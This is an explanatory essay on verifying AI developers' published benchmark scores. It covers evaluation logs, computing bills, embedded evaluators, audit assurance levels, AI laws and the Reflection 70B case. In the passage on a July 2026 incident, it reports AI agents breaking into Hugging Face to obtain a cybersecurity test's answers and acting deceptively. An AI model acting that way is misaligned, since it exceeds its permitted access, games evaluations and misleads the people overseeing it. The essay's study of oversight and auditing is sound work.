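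Even this wouldn't catch a run if nobody requested a number for it. To prevent such runs, the benchmark's owner could withhold the questions and release a fresh set with each number. That requires a large supply of equally difficult questions, which are expensive to write. No leading developer appears to publish a numbered list of its runs. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* does something similar on a small scale by recording four defective launches.

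### Letting the benchmark's owner run the test

A benchmark owner that keeps the questions secret and runs the test itself has a record of every official run. Arena and ARC Prize work roughly this way in 2026. ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's scores at all six effort levels, so readers could see that OpenAI had quoted the highest.

This works only if the owner publishes every result. If companies can test variants privately, as Arena allows, the owner knows about the missing runs but the public doesn't. A company can also submit a specially tuned model, so the owner should test the released version again.

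When the model is closed, the secret questions go to the developer's computers. The developer could save them, privately test later variants, and submit only the one that did best. The test's owner can limit this by replacing questions between tests or by running the model on computers that neither side controls alone.

### Comparing runs with computing bills

Every run uses computing time, so a run that is missing from the published record may still appear on a bill. Suppose a developer declares three runs of 500 tasks, each using about 100,000 tokens per task, for a total of 150 million tokens. If the company hosting the model recorded 500 million tokens for the same evaluation account, the other 350 million are enough for seven more runs. Crashes or tests of the harness may have used some of those tokens, but the developer would have to explain them.

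This resembles the AICPA's letters to every possible creditor, with the advantage that few companies can host a very large model. It would work best for a university that tests a model over the internet, although the university would probably have to give an auditor permission to see the hosting company's records.

The university could still evade the check by using a second account or another host. A developer with its own data centres could evade it much more easily, because it holds both sets of records. It can also hide evaluations among its other work. The Princeton team's 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, which would hardly be noticed in a large developer's computing budget. Developers also test unfinished models throughout training, so an auditor would have to separate those tests from runs of the final model.

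There seems to be no public case of anyone checking a published AI score against computing bills. If a developer uses its own servers, an auditor could start with the job list from the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines. That list is still an internal record, but if a separate department keeps it, the evaluation team can't remove a run without that department's help.

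## Who can see the logs and who can report a false result

Most of the checks described so far need records that only the developer holds. Outsiders can rerun a public test without permission, but they can't read the developer's transcripts or count its runs unless the developer shares its records or an employee discloses them.

### From the public interface to the internal files

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside testing of the most advanced AI systems as of December 2025. Most evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. A few tested models before release, and some government institutes also saw a model's step-by-step reasoning or internal documents. Confidential contracts usually set the terms, and developers could influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluators published.

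Early access to a model doesn't show an evaluator how the company ran its own tests. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it asked the company to answer an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* says the answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. That confidence is reasonable up to a point, but Equity Funding's finance staff also gave the SEC reassuring answers.

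Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst failures happen while a company is still training a model or using it internally. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

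Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators internal access. Anthropic began first, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October. It gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions, while Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that it can't veto METR's conclusions. METR can therefore publish an unfavourable conclusion, but perhaps not the evidence for it.

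OpenAI followed on 16 November with four narrower projects, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. METR is studying OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

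The fourth project is the closest to checking published results against logs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. They will judge whether the tests measure these behaviours well, and will report to the public as well as the company.

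NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the choice of evaluators, since OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

| Access | Example | What it can show about a score |
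|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Epoch AI's reruns | Whether the released model does about as well |
| Early access to the model | METR's tests of GPT-5 | The same, before release |
| Selected internal records | The four OpenAI projects | Whether the selected records support the claim |
| Employee-like access | METR at Anthropic | Potentially, whether the company left runs out |

The last row says "potentially" because METR is at Anthropic to assess risks, and neither organisation has announced a check of benchmark scores.

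### Six days with OpenAI's records

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR then sent people to read the agents' records. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the opening of METR's report, which names three investigators, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and mostly studied 7 to 13 July. METR took no payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

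OpenAI had planned for two days, but it invited the investigators back twice because the first data were incomplete. They received transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages the agents had exchanged.

Three people couldn't read all this in six days, so they used OpenAI's models to search and summarise it. This would have cost about $400,000 at OpenAI's public prices, which OpenAI covered. The main reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, had played a small part in the incident. In one case a reviewing model did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively, and a second reviewer judged the first too harsh. METR saw no evidence that either did this deliberately, but reviewers from other companies would have been a useful check.

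METR couldn't run the model responsible for most of the activity because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI's researchers had lost access too. The investigators therefore couldn't test how the model would have behaved under slightly different conditions. They had also agreed to answer a fixed list of seven questions, which didn't include whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

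noze reports that 7% of the raw transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. A hash taken after the spoofing wouldn't have exposed it.

OpenAI had the right to remove confidential information before publication. METR opens by stating that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. This statement helps readers, but it can't cover records that the investigators never received.

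The investigators still found far more than the state examiners did in 18 days at Equity Funding's offices. But OpenAI had already admitted the break-in, so they weren't looking for something the company denied. Their success is good evidence that outsiders can make sense of a huge set of records quickly, but weaker evidence that they would find a false result a company was trying to hide.

### A published claim and its private version

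METR has compared one of Anthropic's public claims with the company's private records. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote in a public report on the risks of its models that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added in the private version that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

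The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but "about 2" would have been more informative, and only someone with the private version could have known that. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but says it is plausible that the models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

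METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that this information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as investors trust an accountant whose working papers they never see. But the PCAOB inspects the accountants who audit US public companies and can punish them for poor work, while nobody has that power over AI evaluators.

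### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much to trust an audit. The audits would cover a company's safety and security practices, including test results. At the lowest level the auditor relies heavily on what the company says, and at the highest the auditor assumes that the company may be lying.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Main evidence | What it could miss |
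|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Tests of several model versions; written statements by the company; some interviews | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use; internal safety documents; interviews across departments | Long-running concealment and undisclosed training |
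| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin; continuous monitoring | Collusion by several parties, or tampered monitoring equipment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Signed hardware records; tamper-evident logs; several separately chosen audit teams; short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

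Suppose a developer publishes a score of 71%. An AAL-1 auditor could test the model and ask the company how it got the score. An AAL-2 auditor would also rerun a sample of the company's evaluations and compare the results with the logs. Under the proposal, this level is meant to catch a company that selectively reports favourable results, provided the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor.

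A company that deliberately hid nine bad runs out of ten would be harder to catch, because running a finished model for an evaluation takes little computing compared with training a new one. AAL-3 is designed to detect undisclosed major training runs, and only AAL-4 is meant to find relatively small hidden jobs such as evaluations.

The proposal describes the top two levels as not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An AAL-3 auditor needs software that proves where each log came from and a reliable account of how the company used its computers, which is difficult to produce. At AAL-4, auditors would also check the hardware for tampering, partly by destroying sample chips to examine them. Secure systems can let auditors and developers test a model without revealing their secrets to each other, but as of January 2026 these had been tried only on small models outside normal use.

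AAL-3 also calls for several accredited auditors, an oversight body that can inspect their work, and payment from somebody other than the company, and nobody has set these up yet. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. The proof systems and GPU enclaves that appeared later in 2026 help only with the technical requirements.

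METR's position at Anthropic has some features of AAL-2, such as access to internal data and staff. OpenAI's projects have some too, but each covers only part of the company's work. Neither arrangement would reliably expose a company that kept two sets of records.

Several people behind the proposal work for organisations that carry out these assessments, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they could benefit if the proposal is adopted. But they are fairly open about its limits, and AAL-1 as they describe it wouldn't count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

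### Cost, secrecy and payment

The largest developers can afford a million-dollar audit. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. The cost matters more to a small company or a university. Brundage and colleagues reply that audits should match the stakes, so a low-risk system needs only a cheap one, and that automation may reduce the price. Whether automation will do so is uncertain, because the number of records is also growing. Searching mainly one week of OpenAI's records cost about as much as an entire AAL-1 audit might.

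Companies also worry that evaluators will leak their secrets, especially evaluators who work for several competitors. Financial auditors and potential buyers of a company already handle similar material. They may read it on the company's premises or on monitored computers, and the company can show the most sensitive files to only a few members of the team. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against the company. Such a rule could have helped Peat Marwick's accountants when Equity Funding's managers said they were too busy to help.

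These measures protect secrets during the work but don't determine what the public can read. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to describe such limits as essential.

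OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but delaying the report of a false score would mostly help the company, because customers would keep relying on the score.

The objection that a developer pays its own evaluator has the clearest precedent in accounting. Equity Funding supplied a large part of its Los Angeles auditor's business, and Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as later failures of auditors who depended on large clients. Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic's announcement said pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

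In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a partial remedy in its plan for a federal law, which The Decoder summarised. Large developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose their finances and wait before taking jobs at companies they had audited.

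An evaluator can depend on a company that doesn't pay it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many friends at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed the social ties. Gyges adds that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

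Gyges answers the title's question "No", but METR's later work suggests this is too strong. In November METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold and disclosed how much evidence the company had removed. The point about access is harder to answer, because an evaluator who expects to come back next year has a reason to be tactful, whether or not anyone pays them.

Governments could do the audits instead. Brundage and colleagues think most governments would struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology, so they prefer private auditors under a public supervisor like the PCAOB. That arrangement would still not settle who pays for the audits.

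### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law on advanced AI, but none of these laws requires a developer to keep every evaluation log and show it to an outsider.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, covers catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to make a weapon that could kill more than 50 people. Large developers must publish a summary of their tests for these risks, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets but must keep the full text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

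New York's legislature passed a stricter rule on records in June 2025. Its RAISE Act would have required large developers to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, for as long as they offered the model and five years afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says both states' laws already require developers to publish test summaries. Both laws do contain that requirement, but New York's does not apply until the act takes effect.

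The EU's AI Act relies more on inspection than on publication. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, document the results and give the documents to the EU's AI Office on request. The European Commission can also demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Under the text adopted in 2024, the Commission could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026.

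A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. At Equity Funding, five random policies would probably have included a fake one. But if 5% of an evaluation's records were bad, five samples would include a bad one only 23% of the time.

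| | Published result | Retained logs | Outside inspection | Penalty for false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Summary of tests for catastrophic risk | Full text of redacted documents, for five years | Not required | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Similar to California | Similar to California | Not required | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
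| EU AI Act | Not required | Documentation that includes test results | By the Commission or its experts | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading the Commission |
| EU code of practice | Summaries where needed to reduce risk | Documentation for ten years | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | None of its own |

The state laws would cover a developer that ran a bioweapons test six times and reported only the most reassuring result, if this made its public statement misleading. They would probably not cover the same selective reporting on an ordinary coding benchmark. The EU's testing requirements also concern large-scale risks, so most of the scores in a product announcement fall outside the strictest rules everywhere.

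In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive went further and proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the overall pace of development (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The law would require companies to keep the embedded evaluators, which would answer part of Gyges's objection. The proposal is an early outline, and Anthropic notes that no standards exist yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

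The evaluators would also need a specific question to answer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that developers make definite safety claims for evaluators to try to verify or disprove. A claim such as "this score is the average of all three runs we made" would suit this approach because a single undisclosed run would disprove it.

### What employees can report

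An employee may know about a missing run without needing an access agreement. Suppose an engineer at a California developer learns that the company hid five results of a bioweapons test. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may make a report if they have reasonable cause to believe that it reveals a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

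The engineer can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The company must not punish the engineer or use a contract to forbid the report. If it does, the engineer can sue and recover legal fees. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

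An engineer who runs coding benchmarks has less protection under SB 53 because of the engineer's job and the subject of the report. California's broader general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of state or federal law to a government agency or a supervisor, so a report of false advertising could qualify. Neither law lists journalists, stock analysts or outside evaluators among the people an employee may safely tell. Only one of Secrist's two reports, the one to New York's insurance department, resembles what these laws protect.

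The EU's general whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. They can report within the company or to the authorities, and in some cases to the public, for example if the authorities have failed to act.

Evaluators inside a company can talk to its staff but may not be able to publish what they hear. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule keeps rumours out of the reports, and a refusal could be revealing, as Goldblum's was when the SEC asked him for a sworn denial. But the rule also gives the company some control over whether its employees' statements against it are published. Brundage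 and colleagues want the highest assurance levels to include protected channels for employees, and they want rewards for those who report hidden computing.

Yann LeCun's claim that Meta's Llama 4 results were fudged is the clearest insider allegation about published scores. Meta had already denied training on test questions and defended its use of custom versions. LeCun's allegation is broader than the established fact that the version with the high chatbot rating was not the one Meta released. No public investigation has established whether the team also chose different versions for other benchmarks.

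No insider appears to have publicly accused a leading developer of inventing evaluation logs. This is mildly reassuring, since many employees would have reason to object. But at least 15 people took a direct part in Equity Funding's fraud, and it lasted for years before Secrist spoke up. Faking an evaluation log might take only one or two people, so fewer people would be able to report it.

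## What developers gain or risk by misreporting

Equity Funding's false policies brought in cash from reinsurers, and its false profits kept the share price high. Executives gained from the high price because they took much of their pay in shares. Robertson reported that in 1973 Levin was earning $80,000 in salary and $169,000 in stock bonuses.

The reinsurance deals then made it almost impossible to stop, because the company had to invent new policies to pay what it owed on the old ones. In January 1972 an investment executive at Bankers National resigned after three months and told Levin why. The executive remembered Levin replying that he might not have done it if they had met earlier, and adding, "But now we're trapped."

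A false evaluation score creates no debt of this kind, so the exaggeration doesn't have to grow. Suppose a developer publishes 78% for a model that scored 70%, and its next model scores 76%. Customers expect progress, so 76% would look like a step backwards. The developer could add eight points again and publish 84%. Once the true scores passed 92%, the exaggeration would have to shrink, because a score can't exceed 100%. The developer could also stop reporting that benchmark, which companies often do for ordinary reasons.

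That makes a false score easier to maintain than false insurance policies, and probably harder to expose. By Robertson's estimate, at least two dozen junior employees at Equity Funding suspected that something was badly wrong, largely because there were so many false records to handle.

A developer may also want a low score instead of a high one, depending on what the test measures.

| | Invented policy | Inflated capability score | Understated hazard score |
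|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | Cash, profits and a higher share price | Customers, investors and a lead over rivals | An earlier release with fewer safeguards |
| What follows | Yearly payments to the reinsurer | Expectations of a higher score next time | Nothing, unless the model does harm |
| Who can test the claim | The supposed policyholder | Anyone with access to the model and the questions | A few evaluators with dangerous questions and a model without safeguards |

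### What a high score is worth

Investors pay attention to benchmarks. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), a research report on Anthropic before its stock-market listing, rated the durability of the company's lead at 9.0. The first reason it gave was that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on the coding test SWE-bench Pro, compared with 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But the analysts thought the real advantage was the product Claude Code, which brought in $2.5 billion a year and had 54% of the business market for AI coding.

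Customers seem to care more about how well a model works for them than about its benchmark scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which was slow by its recent standards. He thinks its models had for a time compared poorly with rivals' models in practical quality, and lists Opus 4.8 among the versions that people disliked. If he is right, a ten-point lead on a coding benchmark did little to protect sales. Seasonal demand and concerns about how long Anthropic kept Fable users' data may also have slowed growth.

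Competition still gives developers a reason to want flattering scores at each launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 partly to regain its lead in AI coding, and published scores well above competing models', according to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026). In Mowshowitz's summary of its filing, Anthropic told prospective investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI.

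### What a low score is worth

A high score on a test for dangerous abilities can force a developer to add safeguards or delay a release. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), leaves large developers to define their own danger thresholds and decide what to do when a model crosses one. The same company therefore sets the threshold, runs the test and pays for the safeguards.

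GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much can depend on one evaluation result. It was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's safety framework called for special safeguards to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work alone for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said that its tests and internal experts had found no such ability. It had no definitive test for this ability and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led public benchmarks for autonomous work. The objection is fair, although a model can lead a benchmark and still fall short of OpenAI's threshold.

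OpenAI denied breaking the law, and nothing suggests that it falsified a result. It also published the "high" rating itself, which a company trying to hide dangers would be unlikely to do. But it avoided the extra safeguards because of a finding that outsiders could not easily check.

A developer can get a low score without falsifying anything, because a poorly run test usually produces one. The developer might give the model too few turns, or count refusals as inability. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on ExploitBench under a tight turn limit and 11.5% under looser limits. If extra safeguards were required at 10%, the developer would need them only under the looser limits. A hurried team might choose the tight limit without meaning to deceive anyone.

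Outsiders would struggle to notice misreporting because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding. Developers sometimes have an incentive to report high scores on dangerous capabilities, too. OpenAI listed ExploitBench among its launch results, since customers who want help with security may prefer the model that is best at breaking into systems.

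A stock-market listing gives a company some reason to disclose dangers, because investors may sue over risks it left out. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's October 2026 filing deal with risks, including the risk that its safety measures will not keep up with its models. Mowshowitz still thinks the filing plays down the danger considerably. A general warning also hurts a company much less than a test result that delays a launch.

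### Why selection pays better than invention

An invented score can be as high as the developer likes, but a large exaggeration is also the easiest to detect. Suppose single runs of a model vary with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and nine outside groups each rerun the test in the same way. Their average has a standard deviation of 1.6 / √9, or about 0.5 points. The gap between the developer's single run and that average has a standard deviation of

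√(1.6² + 0.53²) ≈ 1.7 points

An honest score would beat the outsiders' average by five points or more about one time in 650, and by two points or more about one time in eight. Choosing the best of ten real runs adds about two points, so a developer could gain that much without inventing anything and could plausibly attribute the gain to chance.

Selecting favorable results also requires less secrecy than inventing them. Neither an engineer who writes 1,500 false transcripts nor a colleague who finds out has an innocent explanation for them. A manager who picks the best of ten runs can call it normal practice and may believe it. SB 53's good-faith exemption would be much easier to claim for a selected score than for an invented one.

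Developers have ways besides selection to get a flattering score from real runs. Nvidia researcher Jim Fan explained in 2024 that a developer could train a model on reworded test questions or give it more computing time per answer. He thought this easy enough to set as student homework, according to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024).

The best-known recent disputes involved tests that people had really run. Meta's Llama 4 rating belonged to a version Meta had not released, and OpenAI compared ARC-AGI-3 scores from different harnesses. These cases can't show how common invented results are, because outsiders noticed them from public information, and an invented result from a private test might never be discovered.

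### Reflection 70B

The closest public case to an invented score is Reflection 70B, an adapted version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced on 5 September 2024. Davison's *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices* recounts his claim that it beat GPT-4o on every benchmark tested. Shumer also promised a larger model the following week and said he expected it to be the best in the world, which raised expectations for the next score before anyone had checked the first.

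Shumer had published the weights, and outsiders tested them within days. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Reflection did worse than the Llama model it was based on. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and said that a version on a private server was better. Artificial Analysis got better results from that version but couldn't confirm which model was answering. New public weights did much worse than the private version, and users found signs that the service sometimes passed questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Shumer wrote "I got ahead of myself" in an apology five days after the launch.

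About a month after the launch, Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published an explanation and new scores. Shumer had invested in Glaive but disclosed this only later. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) lists both sets of scores.

| Benchmark | September | October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
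| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.94% | +1.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 55.3% | 55.6% | +0.3 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 91% | 89.02% | −2.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7% | 70.8% | −8.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2% | 95.22% | −4.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13% | 87.63% | −2.5 |

Chaudhary said that a bug in the evaluation code had mishandled replies from an outside service and inflated some scores, including the two in mathematics. He denied that the service had ever used Claude. He admitted that they should have tested the model before launching it and should not have claimed that it was the best open-source model. Shumer acknowledged that Reflection "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported".

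A bug could plausibly explain the largest drops, and some of the other changes are small. On HumanEval, which has 164 tasks, the model solved only about three fewer. But Chaudhary had claimed to reproduce all but two of the original scores, and Yuchen Jin, whose company had worked to host the model, pointed out that at least four scores had changed. The bug also doesn't explain the signs that Claude was involved.

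Chaudhary released the weights, training data and evaluation code so others could check them. One sceptic replied that a month was long enough to train a new model that behaved like the suspicious service. Hashes of the September weights and logs would have answered this objection. The available evidence shows that several published scores were wrong, but not that anyone invented them.

### Reruns, staff and customers

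Reflection's reported scores were discredited within days because anyone could download the model and test it. The maker of a closed model could have made excuses more easily. But customers use closed models every day, and Epoch AI's reruns found no large exaggerations among eight leading developers.

Employees can discourage misreporting by leaving, since their departures may hurt the company and they may reveal what they know. Ortutay reports that Anthropic listed losing key staff among its risks. But departures did not stop the fraud at Equity Funding. Many executives at Bankers National quit, appalled by how the parent company operated. The investment executive who turned down Levin's offer of a big raise left on fairly friendly terms, and the fraud continued for fourteen months after that.

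Customers deter misreporting more when they can judge the result for themselves. A company that buys a coding model will soon find out whether it can code. But few customers will ever learn whether a model could have helped someone make a weapon, so a false hazard score might not reduce sales at all.

### What the law has punished

The SEC can act without a special law on AI. It has long treated false statements about a company's core technology as securities fraud, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*. In 2024 it fined the investment adviser Delphia $225,000 for claiming to use AI in ways it did not, according to PLANADVISER's *2 Advisers Fined for AI Washing, Marketing Violations*. StoneTurn's *Next Generation Compliance* reports that in January 2025 the SEC brought its first such case against a public company, Presto Automation, for overstating what its voice product could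 do. Both cases concerned what the technology did rather than benchmark scores.

The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, came closer in 2025 with a case against Workado. The company advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but independent testing found it 53% accurate on general writing. The FTC alleged that the model had learned to classify only academic writing. The source of the 98% figure is unclear, but if it was a genuine result on academic texts, this was another real number that the company applied too broadly.

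The FTC announced no fine, though each later violation could cost Workado up to $53,088. The final order requires Workado to have reliable evidence when it makes an accuracy claim and to keep that evidence. This is close to a duty to keep evaluation logs, but it applies only to Workado. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standard for reliable evidence of AI performance is still unsettled, but will probably require information about testing and training.

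Some investor lawsuits concern test results more directly. In one, investors allege that Evolv, which sells an AI weapons detector, manipulated tests it had described as independent. DLA Piper's *AI-related securities class action filings are on the rise* (2025) also mentions complaints that companies did not meaningfully explain how they had tested their AI.

In June 2026 a shareholder sued Microsoft for failing to disclose, among other things, that its main in-house model ranked well below competitors on several benchmarks. The shareholder does not accuse Microsoft of publishing false scores. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on lawsuits against company directors, counted the suit as the twelfth AI-related investor suit of the year, after fourteen in all of 2025.

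No regulator appears to have punished an AI developer over a language model's published benchmark score. This may mean that false scores are rare, or that nobody with legal power has checked.

### Whether the deterrents are strong enough

Critics doubt that the risks of misreporting outweigh the rewards. Velikodny (2026), a legal writer, argues in *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets* that competition has driven companies to exaggerate their AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California's law has no systematic way to verify what developers report. Enforcement therefore depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

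The penalties are also small for the largest companies. Legislators cut the proposed maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) shows that only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. A developer could face several penalties at once, but at that rate even 100 maximum penalties would total less than a day's revenue.

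Investor suits can cost far more, but they are hard to win. Investors generally have to prove that a false statement mattered to the share price and that the company knew it was false or was reckless. National Law Review describes a California case in which a federal court dismissed a suit over a software company's AI claims, even after the investors had rewritten their complaint twice. Proving that two extra benchmark points moved a share price would be even harder.

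States can also use broader laws. The Hugging Face break-in fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. California still sued OpenAI in November 2026, under general state laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, but not of publishing false scores.

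The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If this is true, even a government with the legal power to demand records may struggle to get them.

The critics' case is therefore strongest for hazard tests, where customers can't judge the result and a developer may face only a small fine. It is weaker for public coding or science tests, because reruns would probably expose an invented ten-point lead within a month, though they might well miss a two-point lead obtained by selecting favorable results. No penalty in these cases seems large enough to discourage that kind of selection.
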